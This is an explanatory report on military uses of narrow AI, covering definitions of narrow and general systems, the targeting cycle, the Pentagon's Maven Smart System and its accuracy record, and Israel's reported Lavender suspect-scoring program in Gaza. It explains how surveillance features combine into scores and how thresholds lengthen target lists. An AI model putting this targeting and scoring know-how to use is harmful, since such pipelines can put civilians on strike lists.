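# Military uses of narrow AI and the incentives they create for governments

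## What do narrow, general and dual-use mean for military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by armed forces. In its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, lists autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Many of these systems do a single job. Software that spots vehicles in aerial photographs, for example, cannot plan a fuel delivery. In the last few years armed forces have also started using large language models, which can do many jobs, and several of the biggest technology companies are trying to build AI that could do nearly all human mental work. People disagree about whether success with single-purpose systems makes governments less keen on such general AI, and the dispute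 depends on terms that are often used loosely.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI

Narrow AI is AI built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. It needs retraining before it can take on a new task, according to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay against building smarter-than-human general AI.

The vehicle-spotting software is limited by the way engineers train it. They start with many pictures that people have labelled. For each picture the network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, produces a probability for every label on its list, such as 0.5 for truck, 0.3 for tank and 0.2 for bus. If the picture shows a tank, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the probability for tank comes out a little higher next time, and it repeats this a huge number of times. The finished network can only assign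 those labels. Given a picture of a tractor, it will still divide its probabilities among truck, tank and bus, because those are the only labels on its list.

A general-purpose model can do many tasks without being rebuilt. The usual example is a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Aguirre argues that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training on this single task produces a surprisingly general system, though some people call these models narrow because they too train on one task. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a military example, a chatbot that an American start-up advertised for attack planning. The company had reportedly trained it on military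 doctrine and the laws of war, among other things, and offered it to help choose a munition for a given target. Language models also write computer code, and the Pentagon (the US defence department, which President Trump renamed the Department of War in 2025) has guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect on September 8, 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

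Aguirre distinguishes narrow from general-purpose systems by whether an owner can foresee the range of tasks they can do. A top chess program makes moves that nobody expected, but it only plays chess. A general-purpose model may have abilities that surprise the people who trained it. This difference matters to an armed force that has to test equipment before issuing it, because the testers of a system that labels vehicles at least know which task to test.

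Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The physicist Max Tegmark uses this definition in *The Hopium Wars* and credits it to the AI researcher Shane Legg. Aguirre has a higher standard for "full" AGI, which must match top human experts in roughly everything and be able to learn new skills. He concedes that no single person meets this standard, and in March 2025 he listed no existing example of such a system. Any military example is therefore hypothetical. It might be a single system that could do the work of a whole headquarters, from intelligence analysis to legal advice, and take over an unfamiliar staff job without anyone retraining it.

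There is no obvious place to draw a line between the vehicle labeller and that imaginary headquarters. Adding ships and buildings to the labeller's list makes it a bit less narrow, and replacing it with a model that answers typed questions about any photograph makes it broader still. The munitions chatbot is hard to classify because its makers adapted the methods of a general model to one profession. Researchers have also debated how to classify breadth in AI systems generally. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes Levels of AGI, a framework Google DeepMind presented in 2023, as treating intelligence as continuous and many-sided. But the framework recognised only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied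 they are.

Others have tried to measure generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides human cognition into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychologists' tests of people to score AI systems on each. The language model GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a marked weakness. Those models are no longer new, and the scores matter here mainly because they treat generality as a matter of degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sets out a serious objection to any such measure: performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party claiming generality has often chosen the tasks. A defence contractor that wrote its own test could make a fairly narrow product look general.

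### Autonomy, generality and capability

Breadth is only one of the things that worry people about AGI. Aguirre suggests reading the three letters as three separate properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks, or more plainly, capability). He argues that the great danger, and much of the commercial attraction, comes from combining high levels of all three. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he gives civilian examples of systems that are high in only one property. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is capable.

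Military systems fit the same scheme. The drone in the table below steers itself to a target that its operator has picked. The agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can search databases, run programs or send messages without a person carrying out each step.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier for vehicles | Very low: it produces a label and people do the rest | Very low | High at its one task |
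| Guided drone | Middling: it steers itself but does not choose the target | Low | High at flying and tracking |
| Language-model agent | Low to high, depending on the tools and permissions its users give it | High | High in many fields, uneven across them |

Autonomy does not require intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and a landmine would score close to zero on the other two properties.

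The agent differs from the others because its autonomy is largely a setting. Its users can have it draft an order for an officer to send, or let it send the order itself. How much autonomy they can sensibly give it depends on its reliability, which Aguirre illustrates with arithmetic. If a job takes 20 steps and each step succeeds 97% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 54% of the time (0.97^20). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the figure rises to about 82%. So although the three properties are separate by definition, they affect each other in practice, and a modest gain in capability can make it look reasonable to give the agent a lot of autonomy.

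The scheme also gives a meaning to "tool AI", a term that comes from people who want such systems built instead of AGI. They mean AI that people can control and that serves goals people set. For tools that act by themselves, Aguirre also wants a guarantee limiting what they can do, stated as a probability of failure with reasons to believe the number. The older definition, in the EA Forum's *Tool AI*, is stricter in another way because it requires the AI to resemble a tool rather than an agent. A drone that hunts for targets within strict and proven limits might meet Aguirre's standard but would fail the older one. Tool AI can still do harm under either definition, and Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw.

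### Dual-use technology

A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses. Object recognition, the method behind the vehicle labeller, shows how closely related those uses can be. Suppose a company trains a network to find and label things in video. A warehouse uses it to spot parcels on a conveyor belt and direct each one to the right lorry. A border agency buys the same product, has engineers retrain it on pictures of people and cars in open country, and connects its output to an alarm in a guard post. An arms manufacturer retrains it on pictures of armoured vehicles taken from above and connects its output to the steering of a drone that carries explosives. The training procedure is the same in all three cases, but the pictures, the labels and the equipment that receives the output differ.

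The same software can also have different uses within the armed forces. The ICRC points out that automatic target recognition software might control a weapon directly or only advise the people who choose targets.

This makes military AI programmes hard to count. An inspector can count missiles in a silo, but if she examined the warehouse network and the drone's network, she would find two long lists of numbers and have little basis for telling which one guides a warhead. The budget may not help, because the software can arrive under an ordinary commercial licence or as an update to an aircraft already in service. It is also unclear what she should count, since some autonomous weapons, such as landmines, use no AI, and much military AI has no connection to weapons. Blanchard and Bruun add that the same system's role can change with its configuration, its rules of engagement and the day's orders.

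Control is even harder, because a government that banned the method would close the warehouses too. Aguirre's main proposal for stopping AGI is a cap on the computing power used to train and run AI, which he thinks is enforceable because few companies make the specialised chips. The cap would not affect most of the systems described here, and he notes that image-recognition programs fall well within his proposed limits. Once developers publish a model's weights, the safeguards they built into it give little protection because, Aguirre says, users can generally remove them.

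Adapting a network from parcels to tanks does take work, however. Blanchard and Bruun note that AI tends to fail in surroundings its designers did not plan for, and that it needs complete and accurate data, which many battlefield conditions can spoil. A network that has seen only cardboard boxes under warehouse lights will be useless for recognising vehicles under camouflage nets. Labelled military images and the connection to the weapon are scarcer than the method, so a regulator would probably do better to look for those.

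### The targeting cycle

Armed forces choose and strike targets through a routine called the targeting cycle, in which they find a possible target, check and approve it, strike it, and assess the result. Doctrines divide the cycle differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published ones, including those of the US Air Force and NATO, into four phases.

First, commanders set the goal. Suppose they want to slow the flow of ammunition to an enemy's front line. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that the direct use of AI at this stage was more an aspiration than a fact, though wargames that use AI may influence what commanders think they can achieve.

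In the second phase, analysts look for targets whose loss would serve the goal, such as a depot or a rail bridge. They confirm what each one is, rank them by priority and match a weapon to each. Analysts can use AI at every step. Image recognition finds objects in photographs. Other software flags people whose daily movements resemble those of existing suspects. A language model can suggest a munition. Some commentators hope that software that maps water and power lines will also improve estimates of civilian harm. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting software, belongs largely to this phase.

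The third phase is the mission. A unit locates the depot again, confirms that it is the right one and attacks. Software can track a moving target, show which aircraft are free and compare ways to carry out the strike. Autonomous weapons are used only in this phase.

In the last step, assessment, analysts work out what the strike destroyed. Software can help them estimate the damage from new images and draft the report, and the findings inform the next list of targets.

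In real operations, the phases overlap and sometimes run backwards, and a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three. An officer who approves a strike during the mission may be acting on a choice that software shaped days earlier by putting one building near the top of a list and leaving another off. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

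### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends actions but formally leaves the decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions, and a system may have any of them without the others. It can describe a situation, for instance by filtering reports. It can forecast events, such as where enemy troops will go. It can also recommend a course of action or nominate a target. Such software is older than the current wave of AI, and early versions ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand.

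An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sari (2026) finds that most definitions, including those of the Pentagon and the ICRC, centre on the capacity to "select and engage". The Pentagon's definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so long as they can select and engage targets without further input. The ICRC emphasises that the user cannot say in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where, because it strikes when its sensors match something to a general profile, such as the radar or heat signature of a type of vehicle.

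The guided drone in the table is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because a person chose its target. The ICRC says that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous. The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets an operator has selected.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Pentagon lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual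 tanks, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets. Blanchard and Bruun give a real example, the American Patriot air-defence missile system. Its operator decides whether to engage a detected target in manual mode, but the system engages without the operator in "auto-fire" mode, so the same hardware can fall into either category depending on the mode.

Language-model agents are even harder to fit into the definitions, because an agent may plan a whole series of steps without being part of any weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should classify software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct force against them without a human operator, whether or not it is inside a munition. They argue that the official test already concerns what a system does, not what it is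 made of. The wording is due to change anyway, because on June 5, 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive and told it to review the text every year after that.

The categories differ in how a system's mistakes harm people. An autonomous weapon that takes a civilian lorry for a military one attacks it unless something stops the weapon. If a decision-support system makes the same error, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it, so preventing harm depends on how well that person checks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, because people trust it over their own judgement. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this bias can reduce the decision-maker to a passive approver of whatever the software recommends.

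## How does AI help a military find and choose targets?

American forces find and choose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the data company Palantir. The software marks possible targets on a digital map, and users can choose a target and plan the attack in the same program. According to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), about 50,000 people used the system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

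Maven's budget is secret, and much of what outsiders know about the project comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who conducted hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book on it. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) praises Manson's neutrality but warns that the project's leaders may sometimes have given her a curated view.

### From drone video to a map of the battlefield

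Project Maven started in April 2017 with the single narrow task of picking out objects in drone video. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, wanted software to do this work for them. To show that this was possible, a colleague of his paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, which was enough to impress the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work.

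The team had algorithms running in Somalia by the end of the year. The team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people, Manson says in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The software examined each frame of the video separately, so its marks flickered on and off as it detected a truck in one frame and missed it in the next. The flickering distracted the analysts so much that they disconnected the software. A contractor then worked beside them and adjusted details such as the shape of the mark, since a solid blob could hide whatever a man was carrying on his shoulder. During a raid, the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, Kraus reports.

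Google supplied some of the early algorithms but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Cukor also wanted a single display, similar to Google Earth, where an officer could click on a dot and get its coordinates. Palantir built the winning version, which became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing it for targeting.

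After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps could try Maven in a real war. American staff used it to find Russian forces and sent the Ukrainians "points of interest", a phrase they chose to avoid suggesting that the United States was fighting Russia. These often included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

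### From a sensor to a strike

Maven can show an enemy missile launcher at the edge of a wood only if a sensor has detected it, so the process begins with data feeds. Manson counts about 179 of them. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among the sources that American forces used in Iran. Simply connecting the feeds made a large difference. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that without Maven, the army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to data from commercial and military satellites.

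In the next step, detection, image-recognition software searches the pictures and marks anything that resembles an object on its list, in this case the launcher. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked.

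Maven then plots the detection on a map that also shows the other feeds and the positions of friendly troops. This is called fusion, and it can correct some detection errors. If an intercepted radio signal comes from the same spot as the launcher-shaped object, an analyst has a second reason to believe the label, as long as the two sources are independent. If two feeds repeat the same old database entry, they count as only one piece of evidence.

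The launcher is only an object on a map until an analyst nominates it as a candidate for attack. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, Stanley did this with three clicks when he demonstrated Maven in March 2026. The clicks turned the object into a "detection" and moved it into a workflow, a digital queue that carries each case from the analyst to the officers who must act on it. Commanders can also ask the system for lists of a certain type of target, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and have it rank them by strategic importance. Klare links this ability to a large language model that the Pentagon added in late 2024.

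Maven proposes ways to attack a chosen target. It identifies the friendly unit in the best position to strike and suggests a munition and a direction of approach. An officer picks one of the options, and the software sends the request up the chain of command for approval.

A commander still makes the final decision, but people do less of the work that leads up to it. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers had identified six points where people took part in the decision process. Maven replaced people with computers at three of these points and reduced the human role to supervision at another. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Pentagon had made much use of language models in targeting.

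After the strike, analysts examine new images and record the damage in the same system. Maven can use those reports to produce a new target list within minutes, which can include the launcher if it survived.

### Evidence of speed

US Central Command, which ran the American campaign against Iran, said its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on February 28, 2026. The White House announced on April 8 that they had struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. The United States had never before carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI.

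It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Maven. Stanley says that it helped American forces reach the 13,000, and the head of Central Command has said that AI tools let his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. But Manson told Hendrix that the 1,000 strikes on the first day need not have been because of AI. Planners can list an enemy's airfields and headquarters years before a war, and the number of strikes on the first day then depends mainly on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. Maven should matter more for targets that move or that nobody had listed. The White House total does not separate these from fixed targets listed in advance.

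The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised the whole process, from finding a target to firing live rounds at it. Probasco reports that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

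If that is even roughly right, Maven saves a great deal of staff work. But the corps was firing at practice targets, while the cell in Iraq was fighting a war. Probasco relied largely on interviews with people involved in the project, and she gives no figure for how often either group chose the right target. The corps's commander judged the developers' progress mainly by the efficiency of targeting rather than its accuracy.

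Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to strike. If 20 people split the decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the intelligence agency running Maven, later said that the system could already make 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Software can make recommendations faster than anyone can read them, so this rate doesn't measure how many decisions are made. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, puts capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. At Whitworth's rate, Maven would make 5,000 recommendations in five hours, so he and Manson were probably counting different things.

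### Evidence of accuracy

These numbers don't measure how often the software identified objects correctly, and the public evidence on that is thinner and older. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's score fell below 30%. Newswav links the same low figure to desert terrain, where the weather can change a landscape abruptly. It also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as known problems, but gives no separate score for any of them.

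Using a model in a new country can lower its success rate as much as bad weather can. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

A single accuracy percentage can mislead, because software can both miss real targets and raise false alarms. Suppose a district has 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. The software finds 84 of the launchers but also mistakes 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles for launchers, which adds 99 false alarms. Its maker could truthfully say that it found 84% of the launchers, or that it labelled almost 99% of the vehicles correctly. But more than half of the 183 vehicles it marked as launchers were something else. The published Maven scores do not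 come with this kind of breakdown, so an analyst can learn little from them about how many of Maven's marks to expect to be wrong.

A different, experimental US Air Force program failed in a 2021 test. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the developers had first supplied the program with data from a sensor whose target, one surface-to-surface missile, it viewed obliquely. When they gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, was more worried about the program's 90% confidence level than its low accuracy.

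The change of angle mattered because training adjusts a network's weights to whatever patterns separated the labels in the training pictures. A launcher seen from the side has wheels, a cab and a long tube, and may cast a distinctive shadow, but from above it is roughly a rectangle. If all the training pictures were taken from the side, the network would not have been trained to recognize that rectangle.

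Snow can also make a vehicle harder to recognise by covering its edges and making it the same colour as the ground. Camouflage deliberately breaks up a vehicle's outline, while a decoy imitates the outline of a real weapon. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Fog instead removes detail from the image. More training may help a network use the remaining detail, but it cannot recover detail the camera didn't record.

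The false confidence comes from how a typical classifier calculates probabilities. It gives every label a raw score, raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. Suppose an unfamiliar picture gets a score of 4 for launcher, 1 for lorry and 1 for bus. The three results are about 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so the probability for launcher is 54.6 divided by 60, or 91%. This calculation compares the labels only with one another and doesn't measure whether the picture resembles anything in the network's training data, so an officer who reads "91%" as the chance that the launcher is real could be badly misled.

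Engineers can often repair such failures by retraining the network on pictures from the new conditions. Early in the Ukraine war, Maven's team gathered more satellite images and had companies such as Microsoft retrain the algorithms overnight, using images of the long line of tanks on the road to Kyiv. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed during exercises that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse, and worked with the developers to improve it.

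A single target-recognition algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and these are hard to get for some of the most important targets. An air force can't photograph Chinese missile launchers as freely as a driverless car company can photograph pedestrians, so researchers increasingly make artificial images from the real ones they have. This suggests that recognition will tend to be least reliable at the start of a war in a new place, before anyone has had time to collect the right images.

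Maven is probably better now than these scores suggest, because image recognition has improved and the project has far more data than it had in Somalia. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer comparison with human analysts, so it is unclear how much better Maven is.

The war in Iran has not settled the question either. The White House said all 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones, but *The New York Times* and other news organisations reported that strikes had destroyed civilian facilities. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day. Greater speed also makes accuracy more important. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong thing, increasing the number of strikes from 1,300 to 13,000 increases the number of mistakes from 13 to 130.

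Supporters of Maven argue that good recognition software would save civilians. In 2021, an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that AI on the drones' camera feeds would have saved them. The person in the Somali bushes lends the argument some support, since software that can spot a hidden fighter might also spot a child. Kraus still considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because easier targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes.

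### A permanent programme and buyers abroad

Uncertainty about accuracy has not slowed the Pentagon's purchases. In May 2024 it signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, at first for five of its combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or for a function. A year later it raised the maximum to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, though it may spend less. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

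On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has an established place in the defence budget, so its managers don't have to keep seeking temporary money. Part of the project had already become one after moving in 2023 to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*. Feinberg's memo moved administration of the Smart System from that agency to the Pentagon's AI office, and moved its contracts to an existing army agreement with Palantir. He also promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability.

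Probasco told DefenseScoop that the timetable felt aggressive for a program that had grown so fast. A former senior defence official suspected that the rush had left security flaws. Feinberg's memo did let officials adjust the dates if a task threatened to disrupt service to troops.

There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the deadline. It had appointed a program director by August, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), but eight days before the deadline Harper still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered and did not say it was complete. On October 1 the Marine Corps extended Maven accounts to authorised staff at every level of the units it covers, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026), but this wider use does not show that the administrative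 transfer is finished.

In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and said existing programs would continue without interruption. Its announcement lists Maven among the programs the office supports but does not mention the deadline (reproduced in Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Experts have since urged the office to tell the public more about its work (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

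NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in spring 2025. Poland, a NATO member, has also signed a contract for the system, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). RUSI lists Britain, along with China, Russia and Ukraine, among the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting. This is evidence that British forces use such software, but it doesn't show that they have bought Maven. Stanley says that the Pentagon is working with Britain and other close allies to help them avoid repeating its mistakes.

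## How does AI turn surveillance data into lists of suspects?

Maven's algorithms mostly detect objects, such as missile launchers. Other military software searches for suspected militants by analysing whom people call, which chat groups they belong to and where their phones have been. It scores each person by comparing their records with those of known militants, and officers decide how high a score must be to put someone on a list.

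The most detailed accounts of such software concern Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. They come largely from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported their testimony in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) uses the same testimony, so it is not independent confirmation. The Israeli military disputes much of what the officers said.

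### From phone records to a score

According to the officers, a program called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The campaign group Human Rights Watch had no access to the program, but two officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described something very similar before the war. Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, did so in a 2021 book, and the head of its data science and AI centre in a 2023 lecture.

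The first step is to turn raw records into "features", facts about each person that a computer can compare. Sariel's examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. He wrote that a system could use hundreds or thousands of features. People would choose the first ones, and the software would later find more.

Engineers then train the software on people the army already considers militants. Human Rights Watch identifies the method as "positive unlabeled learning". These people are the positives, and everyone else is unlabelled because some of them may be unidentified militants. The software therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from. It looks for features that are more common among the positives than in the rest of the population.

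A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how features can combine into a score. Suppose 6% of the men in a district are militants, so the odds that any one man is a militant are 6 to 94, or 0.064. Suppose also that 60% of militants have changed phones in the past three months, compared with 10% of other men. Because a recent change of phone is six times as common among militants, it multiplies the odds by six, to 0.38, or a probability of 28%. Sharing a chat group with a known militant might be 20 times as common among militants. If a man has both features, and the two are unrelated, his odds rise to about 7.7 and the probability that he is a militant rises to 88%.

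War can make this calculation wrong. One officer told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime. If half of the ordinary men have also changed phones, a phone change multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the same man's probability is about 61%. Software that used the peacetime figures would still score him at 88.

The choice of training examples also affects the scores. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives", which made civilians with similar calling patterns more likely to get high scores. Another officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war. The known militants may therefore have differed from the junior ones the army now wanted to find.

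### From a score to a list

Before the war, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers checked the evidence on each man. After October 7, the officers said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, too many for the old procedure, so it turned to Lavender to find them.

The length of the list depended on the threshold. Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed with "where you set the bar". He said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold because commanders were shouting for more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, police officers and civil defence workers appeared on the list. The New York Times' *What War by A.I. Actually Looks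 Like* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that Lavender reveals the army's own war aims more than any judgement by a machine, and the testimony about thresholds supports this view.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then approved sweeping use of the list. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm the person was a man, since the armed groups' military wings have no women. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civilian.

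The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

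The first denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". He said the army had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or one built on the same technology. But the lecturer said that people made the final decisions. And because he spoke before the war, the lecture can't show how carefully officers checked names once it began.

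Both accounts of the checking may be partly true. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott suggests that the military describes how its tools and procedures were meant to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks. The air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and doubts that they could have reviewed so many targets properly. Divided equally, the work would have left each lawyer only about 17 minutes per target, though that is still far more than 20 seconds. Some of the targets were probably sites the military had already identified, so the figures are weak evidence about Lavender's list. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, Israeli academics whom Elliott cites, say that lawyers and senior intelligence officers reviewed the software's suggestions, and Mimran says they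 sometimes rejected them. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that readers should be wary of unnamed sources.

Noah Sylvia, an analyst giving his own view in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, says outsiders cannot establish the facts unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. But he thinks the number of strikes makes thorough human analysis of every target less likely, and concludes that Israel used AI to find more targets faster rather than to choose them better. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The evidence that Israel had a tool for scoring people is fairly strong, but the evidence for the figures is weaker, and the 20 seconds come from one officer's description of his own work.

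### What an error rate measures

The 10% figure is easy to misread, even if the officers reported it correctly, because at least four different figures could be called the error rate. In an illustrative population of 500,000 men, 30,000 are fighters. The software correctly flags 90% of the fighters (27,000 men) and wrongly flags 2% of the other 470,000 (9,400 men), so the list has 36,400 names.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
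|---|---|---|
| What share of fighters did the software miss? | 3,000 of 30,000 | 10% |
| What share of other men did it flag? | 9,400 of 470,000 | 2% |
| What share of all men did it classify wrongly? | 12,400 of 500,000 | 2.5% |
| What share of the list is wrong? | 9,400 of 36,400 | 26% |

The last figure is high because only 6% of the men are fighters, a share called the base rate. Missile launchers were also rare among the 10,000 vehicles in the Maven example. The share of the list that is wrong matters most to someone deciding whether to bomb the men on it.

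Lavender's reported 10% is a figure of this last kind, because the staff checked names already on the list. Applied to 37,000 names, it would mean about 3,700 men were listed wrongly. It doesn't measure how many fighters the software missed, and it holds only for the threshold in use when the staff took their sample. Suppose officers in the example lower the threshold until the software catches 95% of the fighters and flags 5% of the other men. The list gains 1,500 fighters and 14,100 others. About nine in ten of the added names are wrong, and the share of wrong names on the whole list rises from 26% to 45%. If the army did lower Lavender's threshold on slow days, the error rate among the names added on those days may have been much higher than 10%.

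The figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. Abraham says they checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, and a member of the Hamas government's police could count as affiliated without being a fighter. One officer asked whether someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left it, should count.

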